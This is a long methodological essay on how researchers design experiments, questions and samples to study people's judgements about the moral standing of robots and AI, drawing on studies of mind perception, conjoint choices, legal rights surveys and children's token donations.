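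Some claims are about differences between existing groups, such as children and adults. In *Developmental changes in perceived moral standing of robots*, Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom (2021) told 116 children about a boy who pushes Drew to the ground and calls him a mean name. They randomly assigned each child to a version in which Drew was another boy, a robot or a toy bear. On a scale from 0 to 3, the children rated the harm at 2.78 for the boy, 2.40 for the robot and 2.04 for the bear. The 157 adults who heard the same stories rated it at 2.27 for the boy, 0.78 for the robot and 0.86 for the bear.

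The researchers could randomly assign the stories, but not the participants' ages. The gap between 2.40 and 0.78 might arise because people lose sympathy for robots as they grow up, or because today's children have grown up with more technology than their parents did. The two groups were also recruited differently, since the adults were Mechanical Turk workers who earned 25 cents and the children were already taking part in another study. Testing whether growing up is the cause would require questioning the same children again years later. The same caution applies to *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), which covers the beliefs of AI researchers and the public, because nobody can randomly assign people to careers in AI.

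Reinecke and colleagues also noticed a gap in their linking assumptions, because someone may agree that a robot can suffer and not care that it does. So in a further experiment they asked 152 children whether it was okay to push Drew. The older children distinguished more sharply between the boy and the robot than the younger ones did.

Testing a claim that judgements depend on something calls for a true experiment, with random assignment. In one of the experiments in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025), 123 people read facts about a sentient AI called Corion, while 133 read a matched set of facts about a Corion that was not sentient. Both groups then answered questions on topics including moral treatment and perceived harm. This tests whether sentience affects people's answers. To test the other half of the claim, that appearance doesn't, researchers would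 have to vary Corion's looks as well.

### Varying many features at once

Sentience and appearance are only two of the features that might matter. Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024), in *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, tested eleven, most at three levels, which allows 157,464 combinations. That is too many to write a story for each, so they used a conjoint experiment, a method common in marketing, in which a computer assembles descriptions from randomly chosen features and people choose between them.

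Each of the 1,163 American participants saw 13 pairs of "artificial beings" side by side in a table and chose the being in each pair that it would be more morally wrong to harm. To keep the tables readable, each participant saw only seven of the eleven features. One being might be very autonomous, fairly cooperative and built for scientific experiments, with a robot-like body, while the other differed in some or all of these respects.

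To estimate the effect of a human-like body, researchers compare how often participants chose the beings described as having one with how often they chose those with no physical body. Since the computer filled in the other features at random, the two groups are on average equally autonomous, equally cooperative and so on, so any sizeable difference between the rates must come from the body. This difference is called the average marginal component effect, and for a human-like body it was 15.9 percentage points. Participants had to pick one being from every pair, so the overall rate is 50%, and the rates for the three kinds of body work out at roughly 42% for no body, 49% for a robot-like one and 58% for a human-like one.

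| Feature | Compared with | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgements, to a great extent | Not at all | 23.7 |
| Expresses emotions, to a great extent | Not at all | 22.1 |
| Recognises emotions, to a great extent | Not at all | 18.4 |
| Cooperates with humans, to a great extent | Not at all | 17.6 |
| Human-like body | No physical body | 15.9 |
| Tries to avoid damage, to a great extent | Not at all | 12.2 |
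| Communicates in human language, to a great extent | Not at all | 11.3 |
| Autonomous, to a great extent | Not at all | 10.6 |
| Complex program, to a great extent | Not at all | 9.1 |
| Uses intelligence, to a great extent | Somewhat | 8.4 |
| Robot-like body | No physical body | 6.6 |
| Purpose: scientific experiments | Social companionship | −8.2 |
| Purpose: work for a business | Social companionship | −9.9 |
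| Purpose: entertainment | Social companionship | −11.5 |

The results differ somewhat from what people say when asked directly. In a pretest, another group had rated the importance of 24 features. They put cooperation first and human language fourth, but in the experiment cooperation came fourth and language had one of the weaker effects.

These numbers have three limitations. Participants had to choose a being from every pair even if they thought that nobody can wrong a machine, so the experiment shows which machines people favour but not whether they grant any of them moral standing. The ranking also depends on which levels were tested. Being "somewhat" cooperative instead of not at all adds 9.9 points, so if "somewhat" had been the highest level, cooperation would have ranked well below a human-like body. Finally, an effect of 16 points could come from nearly everyone leaning slightly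 towards human-like bodies, or from a minority who chose them every time.

Ladak and colleagues deliberately avoided saying whether any of the beings felt anything, because some people think that an AI can't. They wrote "expresses emotions", for example, and left participants to draw their own conclusions. Participants may have taken the human-like body as a clue to feeling, and McLaughlin and Rose don't object to that. The effect of the body therefore isn't clear evidence that people care about appearance for its own sake.

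Ladak and colleagues think this explanation is less likely because the descriptions already contained other signs of a mind, but this may not help their case much.

In the experiments behind *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness*, people attributed more consciousness to an imagined AI when it had a physical body, so they seem to treat a body as a clue to consciousness. A robot-like body added 6.6 points compared with no body, and looking human added another 9.3, so part of the effect has little to do with looks.

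Participants may also have imagined different acts, since one can kick a robot but only delete a program. To check this, Ladak and colleagues asked 20 more people why they chose as they did. Most gave reasons about the beings themselves, and almost half said they had picked the ones with features that made them seem more human.

The top of the table fits less well with the view that people judge by sentience. Acting on moral judgements is not an obvious sign that a being can feel, yet it had almost twice the effect of trying to avoid damage, which looks much more like a sign of pain. Ladak and colleagues suggest that people find AI threatening and care about it only if it seems to mean well. That may be right, but participants could also think that only a being with feelings can make moral judgements. To separate these explanations, researchers have to tell participants what the machine feels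 or ask them what they think it feels.

### Stating the contested fact

Many experiments use stories that present as fact something philosophers dispute or engineers can't yet build. The claim being tested determines what the researcher should stipulate and what she should leave open.

McLaughlin and Rose wanted to test whether people accept what they call nomological behaviourism, the view that the laws of nature guarantee that two beings with exactly the same dispositions to behave are also alike in consciousness. Their story therefore specified how a robot behaves but not whether it feels anything. Participants read about Kymoto, a Japanese company that builds robot babies out of steel and silicon to train teenagers in childcare. Even after a full day with one, nobody can tell it from a human baby by its looks or behaviour. A bee then stings both Jane, a normal two-week-old, and Jane-R,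 her robot double. Participants rated from 1 to 6 how far they agreed that each feels pain. They also rated itches, warmth and pressure, and answered the same questions about koalas, praying mantises, Venus flytraps and their robot copies.

People credited the living things with far more sensation than the robots. They even tended to credit the Venus flytrap with more feeling than the robot baby, which suggests that what a thing is made of can outweigh a great deal of behaviour in people's judgments. In a second study with 170 participants, those who scored well on a test of reflective thinking tended to be less willing to attribute feelings to the robots.

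This bears on Danaher's remark about how much we rely on behaviour in everyday life. If people think a robot that behaves just like a baby feels nothing, they don't treat behaviour as enough to show feeling. They may still rely mostly on behaviour with people and animals, whose bodies are like ours. A behaviourist can also point out that the robot babies don't grow, so they don't behave quite like human babies. And participants always rated the robot immediately before its living counterpart, which may have encouraged them to look for a contrast.

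De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Robot Speciesism*, also stipulated something about the machine's mind. In one of their six studies, they showed 201 people a picture of a woman who worked in a health shop. They told half of the participants that she was human and the rest that she represented a future robot, "completely indistinguishable from humans in every way", which could pass as human in long conversations and do everything that human employees can do at work. Participants rated how much she had consciousness, a soul, empathy and the ability to experience meaning, on a scale from 0 to 10. The average rating was 7.01 for the human and 1.72 for the robot.

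In another of the studies, De Freitas and colleagues recruited 600 people and kept the 519 who passed a comprehension check. All of them read about a robot that was indistinguishable from humans "both physically and mentally". One group also learned that these robots work in radioactive mines and die early from the damage, a second learned that the robots wear out naturally and eventually die, and a third learned nothing further. On a scale from 0 to 100, moral concern for the robots averaged 35 in the first group, 49 in the second and 51 in the third. The first group also rated the robots as less able to understand that they were being harmed, at 40 compared with 49 in the second group and 47 in the third.

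De Freitas and colleagues conclude that people deny minds to robots because they favour their own species and want to feel comfortable about using robots for nasty jobs. But participants who denied that the shop robot was conscious weren't necessarily prejudiced, even if they were mistaken, because nothing they had read contradicted their answer. The researchers explained "indistinguishable" by what the robots can do and whom they can fool, so a participant might reasonably picture a flawless imitation, like a perfect forgery, that isn't conscious.

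### When participants don't accept the story

In a seminar, a philosopher can tell a doubter to accept the premise of a thought experiment. Someone who fills in a questionnaire alone cannot object, and may answer about the sort of robot she believes in instead. Even in the group that read nothing about mines or wear, participants gave the "mentally indistinguishable" robots only 47 out of 100 for the capacity to understand harm. De Freitas and colleagues treat this reluctance as part of the finding, but it is a failure for a researcher who wants to know whether standing depends on sentience, because many participants never judged the case she described.

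Reluctance to attribute consciousness to AI is common. *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness* reports experiments in which a total of 3,455 people imagined AI systems that match humans in behaviour, appearance and function. On average, they rated even the most advanced systems about as conscious as an ant, though some gave very high ratings.

Refusal can create a false effect as well as blur the results. In the study with four robots, every participant might judge by sentience alone, giving 5.5 to a robot she believes can feel and 2.5 to one she believes can't. If 20% of those who read about the human-looking robot in pain refuse to believe in its pain, compared with 60% of those who read about the metal box, the human-looking robot averages 4.9 and the box 3.7. Averaged over all four versions, looking human raises the rating by 0.6 points, more than the researcher's threshold of half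 a point. She would wrongly conclude that her participants care about looks in themselves.

An ordinary comprehension check won't catch this. De Freitas and colleagues checked whether people had understood the scenario, but someone could pass while convinced that the robot had no mind. In two of the earlier studies they also asked an open question about anything suspicious. Five participants in one of these didn't believe that the woman in the picture was a robot, but that is a doubt about the picture, not about the robot's mind. In another study, participants found the perfect robot about as easy to imagine as a person (7.71 and 7.86 out of 10), but they may have imagined it without feelings. McLaughlin and Rose came closer by asking whether the Kymoto story was possible. In their two studies 78% and 74% said yes, so about a quarter had doubts of some kind. Even those who said yes had agreed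 only that such robots might exist.

A better check is to ask participants, after the main rating, whether the robot felt pain according to the story and how sure they were, when giving that rating, that it really did. A version about a human helps as a comparison. If people are 95% sure that the human felt pain but 50% sure that the robot did, they haven't accepted the stipulation. The researcher should also compare acceptance between the human-looking robot and the box, ideally in a pilot study, while she can still change the wording.

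Dropping everyone who refused to accept the story would undo the random assignment that made the groups alike. In the example, 80% of one group would remain but only 40% of the other, and people who readily believe that a metal box feels pain are probably unusual in other ways. It is safer to report the results for everyone and then, separately, for those who accepted the story.

A researcher can also ask a conditional question, such as "If this robot really did feel pain, how wrong would it be to harm it?" Participants who doubt that the robot feels pain can still answer. But the wording draws everyone's attention to pain, so their answers may exaggerate how much they usually care about it.

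### Other differences between the versions

A confound is a difference between conditions, other than the one being tested, that could have produced the result. De Freitas and colleagues avoided one by using the same pictures for humans and perfect robots, so that appearance couldn't explain why people felt less comfortable with the robots. In the mining study, if they had compared the miners only with robots that never die, the mere mention of death might have lowered people's concern. They made this explanation unlikely by including robots that wear out naturally.

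The mining story, however, also differs from the others in describing the mines as too hazardous for humans. Participants may have reasoned that a person will have to go down if a robot doesn't, which is a reason to accept the robot's death even if it has a mind. The description may also have suggested to them that robots and humans are not equal. In the researchers' analysis, the lower ratings of the robots' capacity to understand harm account for about 4 of the nearly 16 points of moral concern that separate the miners from the robots in the basic story. A version in which the robots die in the mines to make phones slightly cheaper would remove the motive of protecting people.

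Confounds are especially hard to avoid when researchers try to make a stipulation more believable. De Freitas and colleagues showed 200 people a video in which a professor argued either that robots could have conscious minds or that they couldn't. Belief in robot minds averaged 6.36 out of 10 after the first video and 3.02 after the second, so a lecture can change people's views substantially. But viewers found the professor who denied robot minds more convincing. The researchers rightly point out that this worked against their hypothesis, though the videos may have differed in other ways that nobody measured.

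Similarly, in *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness*, attributions of consciousness rose most when the AI was described as having gradually developed from a human being and kept that person's memories. A researcher could use this description to get participants to accept that a machine is sentient. But if they then objected to harming the machine, they might be thinking of the person it used to be. She would need to compare it with an AI that had the same history but felt nothing, which some participants would no doubt find hard to believe.

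### Described robots and real ones

People may also treat a robot in front of them differently from one described in a table. Ladak and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment measures hypothetical preferences, and compare it with privacy studies, in which people consistently say they value their privacy but behave online as if they didn't. They also mention users of the companion chatbot Replika who felt guilty about causing its "death" by deleting the app, and an experiment in which people hesitated more to switch off an agreeable robot than a disagreeable one. McLaughlin and Rose note that soldiers have risked their lives to save bomb-detecting robots, though presumably few of them would have said in a questionnaire that the robot could feel.

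Described cases can still be suitable for testing some claims. McLaughlin and Rose distinguish our gut reactions to eyes, voices and lifelike movement from the judgements we reach when we have time to think. They suspect that their participants, who read a detailed story under no time pressure, were not just giving gut reactions, though they admit they can't be sure. If a claim is about the principles people accept on reflection, a written story may test it better than an encounter with a lifelike robot. To test a claim about how people respond when they meet a machine, researchers need to have participants meet one.

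Real interaction also limits what a researcher can vary. She can give a robot a new face or voice, but she can't build one robot that certainly feels pain and another that certainly doesn't, so outside a story she can vary only what people believe about a robot's feelings. She might show half the participants an article by a scientist who thinks that chatbots may be conscious and the other half one by a scientist who disagrees, then have everyone talk to the same chatbot for twenty minutes. Both articles could be genuine, so she wouldn't have to deceive anyone, but she would still have to ask participants afterwards what they believed.

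## Measuring moral standing with questions and choices

After writing her versions of the gardener story, a researcher has to decide what to ask participants about them. She could ask how much pain the robot feels, how wrong it is to harm it, whether the law should protect it, or how much they would give up for its sake. The same participant may rate a robot low on one of these measures and fairly high on another. A question has construct validity if it measures what the researcher wants to measure, which here is whether participants think the machine counts morally for its own sake.

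### Rating a machine's mind

Psychologists often start with mind perception, the extent to which people think an entity has a mind. In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) asked people to compare 13 characters, including a baby, a robot and God. Respondents saw photographs and short descriptions, chose a survey about one capacity, such as feeling fear or making plans, and judged which of two characters had more of it. According to Science News' *Two dimensions of mind perception*, 2,399 people took part online.

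The researchers averaged the answers, so that each character had one score for each of 18 capacities, and looked at which capacities went together. If the characters that people consider most capable of hunger are also those they consider most capable of fear, both answers probably come from one underlying judgement. The researchers used a form of factor analysis, which looks for a small number of dimensions that can reproduce most of the differences between the scores. They found two:

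- Experience covers hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage, desire, personality, consciousness, pride, embarrassment and joy.
- Agency covers self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought.

Experience accounted for 88% of the variance across the 18 capacities, and agency for 8%. Respondents gave the robot moderate agency, between a young chimpanzee's and a five-year-old's, and about as much experience as a dead person. They tended to think that characters with more agency deserved more blame for their actions, and that those with more experience deserved more protection from harm.

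Researchers still disagree about the number of dimensions. In *Evidence of the unidimensional structure of mind perception*, Tzelios, Williams and colleagues (2022) concluded from four studies that a single dimension describes people's judgements best, which fits with one factor having accounted for so much of the variance. Kara Weisman and colleagues, also in four studies, found three dimensions, which they called body, heart and mind.

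The questions can also group differently when participants rate robots. In *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*, they first fell into three groups, one of them for morality and understanding emotions, and the researchers then told the software to produce two. In *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*, morality grouped with experience instead of agency. Consciousness split almost evenly, with a loading (a measure of how closely a question follows a dimension) of 0.39 on experience and 0.44 on agency. On Chalmers's view, consciousness is enough for moral standing, even without pleasure or suffering. A combined experience score mixes consciousness with pleasure and suffering, so a researcher testing this view would have to ask about them separately.

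An experience scale is a good way to find out what people think a machine can feel, but it isn't a neutral measure of moral standing. A researcher who used it to measure standing would find that standing depends on experience whatever her participants answered, because she would have measured the same thing twice. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh deny that standing depends on experience. Someone who would never let anyone harm her household robot, but who rates its capacity for pain at 0 out of 100, fits their theory rather well. Yet on the experience scale she would look like someone who denies the robot any standing.

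An agency scale favours other theories. Gray and colleagues connected agency with blame, but some philosophers think similar capacities make a being matter morally. In *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities*, Harris and Anthis (2021) reviewed 294 academic works and found that scholars most often appeal to sentience or consciousness, while others appeal to autonomy, self-control, rationality or moral reasoning. They also describe Luciano Floridi's "information ethics", which neither scale would help to test because it holds that everything has some intrinsic moral value as an informational object.

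### Asking about standing and harm directly

A researcher can also ask people directly whether an entity matters morally. Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, asked about both minds and morality, so readers can see how far the two sets of answers agree. They recruited Americans through Prolific and kept 975 who passed all four attention checks. Each participant saw 13 of 26 entities, each with a picture and a two-sentence description, and answered eight questions about each entity on scales from 0 to 100.

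Two questions were about agency (making plans and self-control) and two were about experience (pain and pleasure). Two more were about moral agency (how wrong it would be for the entity to harm a person, and how much it would deserve to be held responsible for a bad outcome). The last two were about moral patiency (how wrong it would be to harm the entity, and how much it deserves to be treated with moral concern).

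| Rating | Lowest AI | Highest AI | Lowest of all 26 | Adult human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Jennie, 21.9 | Cicero, 39.4 | Rock, 4.0 | 93.7 |
| Experience | Roomba, 4.9 | Jennie, 16.9 | Plate, 3.6 | 96.9 |
| Moral agency | Roomba, 23.2 | Tesla self-driving car, 54.6 | Plate, 9.3 | 94.3 |
| Moral patiency | Roomba, 18.4 | Jennie, 35.9 | Rock, 11.7 | 95.4 |

Jennie is a robot puppy, Cicero is a program that plays the board game Diplomacy, and Roomba is a robot vacuum cleaner. The three chatbots, which were ChatGPT, the companion chatbot Replika and the mental-health chatbot Wysa, fell inside these ranges. ChatGPT did not differ significantly from a rock or a hard drive on experience, and Replika scored only slightly higher. ChatGPT was level with a cat on moral agency, while Replika and Wysa scored above every animal except the chimpanzee. All three chatbots scored above the rock and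 far below an ant on moral patiency. The study appeared in spring 2025, and people may rate newer chatbots differently.

Participants thought ChatGPT was no more capable of feeling than a rock, but still gave it somewhat more moral concern. They credited the river with almost no mind but gave it high moral patiency. They may think that a river matters for its own sake, or they may have been thinking of the people and fish that need it, and we can't tell which from their answers.

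For the 14 AIs, Ladak and colleagues estimated how the mind ratings predict moral patiency:

moral patiency ≈ 17.2 + 0.20 × agency + 0.43 × experience

Ten more points of experience go with about four more points of moral patiency, and ten more points of agency with about two. An AI rated zero on both would still have a predicted moral patiency of about 17. Jennie's average ratings for agency and experience predict a score of about 29, but participants gave it 36. Together, the two mind ratings accounted for only 18% of the variation in the AIs' moral patiency. That figure may exaggerate the connection, because participants answered all eight questions about an entity on one page and may have tried to make their answers consistent. The researchers point out that the four AIs with the most moral patiency all have physical bodies.

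Of the two questions about patiency, the one about moral concern is closer to moral standing, and it doesn't commit anyone to a view about where standing comes from. But people rarely talk about treating things "with moral concern", so they may interpret the question differently. The question about harm is easier to understand, but it suits theories on which we wrong a being by making its life go worse. A participant who agrees with Chalmers may be unsure what would count as harming a conscious machine that can't suffer. Someone who shares Darling's worry about cruelty can also give a high answer for a robot that she regards as a mere object, or she may be thinking of what it would cost the owner to repair a damaged Tesla. After further analysis, the researchers think concern for owners is unlikely to explain their findings, though they accept that two questions can't fully separate it from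 concern for the machine.

Answers to the two patiency questions agreed closely. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of agreement that normally runs from 0 to 1, was 0.88. This is a good sign that the questions measure something consistently, but the answers would agree just as closely if participants had been thinking of repair costs both times.

### How the wording moves answers

Harris and Anthis found five surveys that asked whether artificial entities might deserve moral consideration in the future. Agreement ranged from 9.4% to 70%. The surveys differed in both wording and participants, who came from different countries and included students, people recruited online and members of the World Transhumanist Association, who are not representative of the public on this subject. It is therefore unclear how much of the 60-point gap comes from the wording.

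The effect of a question is easier to see when the same people answer two versions. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* reports what 231 AI researchers thought an AI should have if they were confident that it had subjective experience. About 29% agreed that it should be able to express some civil and political rights, and 49% disagreed. For "computing rights", 35% agreed and 40% disagreed. The AI's mind is the same in both questions, so anyone who cites either figure as support for "AI rights" should specify which rights.

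The answer options also affect the results. Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom told children stories in which a boy attacks Drew, who is another boy, a robot or a toy bear. They asked whether this hurt Drew and, if the child said yes, how much. On the resulting scale from 0 to 3, children rated the bear as clearly less hurt than the boy. But the yes and no answers alone did not differ significantly between the boy, the robot and the bear. A researcher who asked only the first question could have concluded that children think a toy bear is as easy to hurt as a child.

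Some researchers avoid abstract words by asking about particular acts. *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025) includes 20 ways of treating AI, such as thanking an assistant, deleting a personal AI that asks not to be "killed" and shutting down an AI that claims to be conscious. Participants can answer these without a theory of moral standing, but their answers may reflect other considerations. Someone may thank an assistant out of habit, or object to deleting an AI because she would lose years of conversations. General words such as "respect", by contrast, don't specify how an AI should be treated. In a survey the paper cites, Americans said both that sentient AIs deserve respect and that they should remain subservient.

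### Legal protection, personhood and the right to sue

Researchers often ask about legal rights because such questions sound concrete and matter to policy. In *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence*, Martínez and Winter (2021) asked 1,061 American adults three such questions. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much the legal system should protect the welfare of nine groups, including artificial intelligence capable of feeling pleasure and pain. They then said whether each group includes at least some "persons", and whether it should have the right to bring a lawsuit in at least some cases. Lawyers call this right "standing", which differs from moral standing.

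| Group | Desired protection (average, 0–100) | Includes some persons (% endorsing) | Right to sue (% endorsing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans in the country | 93.7 | 90.7 | 90.6 |
| The environment | 84.8 | 54.0 | 60.5 |
| Non-human animals | 73.0 | 48.1 | 47.7 |
| Humans in the next 100 years | 70.0 | 64.1 | 43.8 |
| Humans outside the country | 67.8 | 80.2 | 71.3 |
| Unions | 67.7 | 74.6 | 82.2 |
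| Humans more than 100 years from now | 63.0 | 61.8 | 41.4 |
| Sentient AI | 50.0 | 33.4 | 34.9 |
| Corporations | 48.1 | 54.0 | 66.7 |

The first column shows average ratings and the other two show percentages of people, so one can't subtract the 33 for AI from the 50, but one can compare the order of the groups across columns. Corporations rank last for protection but fourth for the right to sue, ahead of the environment, which ranks second for protection. Most participants thought that the distant future will contain persons, but only 41% would let those persons sue, perhaps because nobody could ask them what they want.

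Sentient AI comes last or next to last on all three measures. Martínez and Winter conclude that laypeople don't consider the capacity for pleasure and pain sufficient for legal rights. If participants accepted that the AI was sentient, which the survey didn't check, this seems a fair conclusion about personhood and lawsuits. But someone can think it wrong to torment such a machine, and want the law to forbid it, without wanting the machine to be a legal person or to have the right to sue. The results therefore don't show that two-thirds of participants deny sentient AI any moral standing. Participants also rated the law's current protection of sentient AI at about 24, and on average they wanted roughly twice that much.

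Which groups support the machine also depends on the question. Liberals wanted more protection for sentient AI than conservatives did and were more likely to say that some sentient AI are persons, but the two groups didn't differ significantly on lawsuits. In an earlier survey of more than 500 American law professors, only about 6% counted any artificially intelligent beings as persons under the law. Martínez and Winter suspect that lawyers and laypeople understand "person" differently, since the two groups also disagreed about other entities even though the questions were worded almost identically.

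A question about suing suits theories that give moral standing to beings that can act for themselves and make claims on others. On any theory that gives standing to helpless beings, the answers will understate a machine's standing. A question about legal protection sets a lower bar, but participants can favor protection for Darling's reasons, without thinking that anyone can wrong the machine.

### What people will give up

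People can tick "very wrong" on a questionnaire without giving anything up. In *Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots*, Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom therefore used stories about Drew that also included a choice requiring a sacrifice. The journal version covers 415 children in three experiments and 156 adults in another.

The judgements alone vary with the question. Adults thought the robot was hurt about as little as the toy bear. But when they rated how much trouble the attacker deserved, again from 0 to 3, the robot's attacker scored only 0.37 points below the boy's, while the bear's scored 0.93 points below. People who deny that a robot suffers may still want to punish someone for pushing it over. In the first experiment with children, the robot scored well below the boy for experience (1.75 and 2.50), but its attacker scored nearly as high as the boy's for deserved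 trouble (2.43 and 2.58).

For the choice that involved giving something up, 151 children aged five to ten played a version of the Dictator Game, in which one player decides alone how to divide something. Each child had four tokens and could keep them to spend on a prize or give any number of them to the boy, the robot, the toy bear or a rock. After correcting for the number of comparisons, the researchers found only that the boy and the robot each received more than the rock. They had expected the boy to receive the most, followed by the robot, but the difference between the two was not significant. This doesn't prove that the children treated them equally.

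Another 148 children distinguished more sharply between the robot and the boy in their judgements than other children did in their donations. They thought it more okay to push the robot. Since different children made the judgements and the donations, we don't know whether any child would have said one thing and done another. Both measures changed with age in the same way, as older children judged attacks on the robot less harshly and gave it fewer tokens compared with the boy. The researchers had planned to give adults the donation task too but didn't, so the two measures can't be compared for adults.

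Researchers could also draw different conclusions about theory from the two measures. Ratings of experience were better than ratings of agency at predicting judgements about whether it was okay to attack someone (coefficients of 0.24 and 0.13). The two ratings predicted donations about equally well (0.12 and 0.11). The differences are small and the samples were separate, but a researcher with only the donation data would have less reason to think that experience matters most to children.

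A measure isn't valid just because it requires children to give something up. Some children gave tokens to the rock, which suggests that they were playing along or being polite, and they all made their choices in front of an experimenter. Earlier studies had found that people share more or less with a robot depending on how likeable or useful it seems. The measure also has a philosophical problem, because we can owe it to someone not to push him over without owing him a share of our tokens. A child who believes that robots matter may still give a robot no tokens because it has no use for a prize.

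The donation task fits Gunkel and Coeckelbergh's approach better than the mind ratings do, because it records how children treat the robot whatever they believe about its mind. It would fit even better if the child had lived with the robot. Reinecke and colleagues admit that they can't tell whether children took the question about what is "okay" to be about the robot's own worth or its value to someone else.

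### The same rating for different reasons

In *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 201 people to watch one of three short videos. In one, a person tears the legs off a spider-like robot. In another, people kick and push a two-legged robot until it falls. In the third, people hit, shove and taunt a humanoid robot. Participants then rated their anger and answered open questions about the video.

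Average anger was almost the same for the two-legged robot (4.19) and the humanoid (4.12), and lower for the spider (3.04). In their written answers, many people who saw the two-legged robot condemned the attackers, and one felt "anger at the way people react to things that cannot fight back". Many who saw the humanoid discussed it as if it were alive, and one wanted it to have "the right to exist". Those who saw the spider wrote mainly about property, and some objected that it is wasteful to destroy a working machine.

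*Whether We Care, How We Reason* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) divides participants by moral outlook, classing them as more "progressive" the more weight they put on care and fairness relative to loyalty, authority and purity. The paper reports no effect of outlook on anger, but participants' reasons differed. Among those who saw the two-legged robot or the humanoid, less progressive participants mostly judged the attackers' character, and some added that one shouldn't mistreat expensive property. More progressive participants also criticised the attackers, but often said that robots should have legal protection if they become sentient. The 2026 paper has the same number of participants as the 2025 one, the same average age, the same numbers of men and women, and the same statistical result for how human the robots seemed. It is almost certainly a second analysis of the same data rather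 than a replication.

Three viewers could all rate their anger at 5 for different reasons. One might hate waste, another might despise bullies, and the third might think that the attackers wronged the robot. The average would be 5, but only the third viewer's rating would support the robot's moral standing. Neither paper matches each viewer's rating with their reasons, so we can't tell how common each reason was among viewers who chose 5.

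The comparison between robots is also rather rough. Tearing off legs is a different act from kicking, and may bring property to mind whatever the victim looks like. The 2025 paper calls the third robot a humanoid when it describes the videos but a four-legged, animal-like robot when it describes the answers, so participants' comparisons with animals deserve little weight. Anger is also not a judgement that someone has done wrong, and the ratings were an incomplete measure even of anger. Software analysing participants' faces through their webcams detected far more brief expressions of anger at the attack on the two-legged robot than at the attack on the humanoid.

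### Choosing and testing the questions

For the robot gardener, a researcher would do well to ask several questions, each open to a different kind of error. These could cover to what extent the robot feels pain, whether the owner's behaviour shows bad character or wastes valuable property, and whether the law should stop that behaviour. To ask about the robot itself, she might write: "Suppose nobody ever finds out and the robot works perfectly the next day. Has the owner still wronged the robot itself?" This wording rules out repair costs and a bad example to children as reasons for answering yes, but participants could still be judging the owner's character.

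A researcher who uses several measures of moral standing should say in advance which one will test her hypothesis. If she has five independent measures, and each has a 5% chance of showing a difference where there is none, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Without a prior commitment, she could easily build the paper around whichever measure showed a difference.

Comparison cases help a researcher find out what a question measures. If she asks about a robot, she could ask the same question about a dog and a valuable painting. If the painting scores as high as the dog, participants are probably answering about value or damage, and the robot's score is weak evidence about its moral standing. For the same reason, a forced choice between two machines, as in the conjoint experiment, needs an extra question about whether it would be wrong to harm either of them.

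Open questions should come after the main rating, so that having to explain an answer doesn't change it. "Why did you give that answer?" is usually enough. Two people who don't know which version of the story each participant read can then sort the reasons into categories such as the robot itself, the owner, property and effects on others. The researcher should report the ratings separately for each category to show how many of the high ratings had anything to do with the robot's standing.

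Before the main study, a researcher can ask fifteen or twenty people to explain each question in their own words. If several of them think "The owner wrongs the robot" means that the owner uses it incorrectly, she has avoided paying for a large, useless sample. When two wordings both seem reasonable, she can randomly assign half the participants to each. If people object more when the robot has a human voice, whether the question says "harm" or "mistreat", then the choice between those two words didn't create the effect.

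She should also vary the order of the questions. Martínez and Winter randomised the order within each part of their survey, but everyone answered the questions about protection before those about personhood and lawsuits. In the gardener study, half the participants could rate the robot's pain before rating how wrong the owner's behaviour is, and the other half could answer in the reverse order. If the robot's pain raises the wrongness rating by three points in the first group and by one and a half in the second, the question about pain has probably made people attend to it more. The second figure is then the better guide to how much weight people give to pain without being prompted.

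## Choosing participants and generalising from them

A researcher has to identify whose judgement her claim concerns before she picks a panel or decides how many people to recruit, because a sample that suits one claim about the robot gardener may be nearly useless for another.

### Whose judgement matters

Suppose the claim is that, in the sense shared by all competent speakers, nobody can "wrong" a machine that feels nothing. If nearly all speakers share the concept, almost any group of them will reveal it, so the sample doesn't need to match the national proportions of old and young people. It does need to be varied, because a researcher who asks only twenty-year-old students won't notice if their grandparents use "wrong" differently.

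The claim that the public would accept a law against abusing robots is about the people who would live under the law, each counted equally, so the proportion who support it matters. If 55% of the sample support the law but only 45% of the country does, a researcher who generalises from the sample will wrongly report that most people support it.

A claim about considered judgement is about what people think after they have had time, information and some objections to answer. A four-minute survey can't show this, even with a perfectly representative sample. The researcher might learn more from sixty people who spend a weekend hearing the arguments and answer the questions both before and after. But people who will give up a weekend to discuss robots are hardly typical. She should at least pay them properly, and compare their first answers with those of a larger sample to see how unusual their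 views were to begin with.

### How people get into a sample

A convenience sample consists of whoever is easy to reach, such as a lecturer's students or the first 300 people who accept a study on Prolific. A quota sample also consists of people who are easy to reach, but the researcher decides in advance how many to take from each group. If women make up 51% of adults, she closes a study of 1,000 people to women once 510 have joined. Prolific's "representative sample" option sets quotas for age, sex and ethnicity, and sometimes for political affiliation.

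To get a probability sample, researchers select people at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population, such as postal addresses, so that everyone it covers has a known chance of being invited. Some organisations recruit a standing panel this way and then question it online, so an online study can use a probability sample. People sign themselves up to Prolific and Mechanical Turk, which pollsters would call opt-in panels.

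Quotas control how many sixty-year-olds take part, but not which ones. A sixty-year-old who does studies on Prolific is at ease with computers, has spare time and doesn't mind answering strangers' questions for small sums. Researchers call this self-selection. Leaving chance aside, the error it causes in an average is

error = share of the population missing from the sample × (average of those in it − average of those missing).

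If 60% of panel members condemn the gardener's owner, compared with 50% of other adults, and 99% of adults don't belong to the panel, the panel's figure is 9.9 percentage points higher than the figure for all adults. Questioning 50,000 members instead of 500 would not reduce this error.

Panel members are also unusually familiar with surveys. Many Mechanical Turk workers have already seen the trolley problem in other studies, and those who have tend to distinguish less sharply between its versions. As more researchers use a story about a robot that may feel pain, participants could likewise become less sensitive to differences between its versions.

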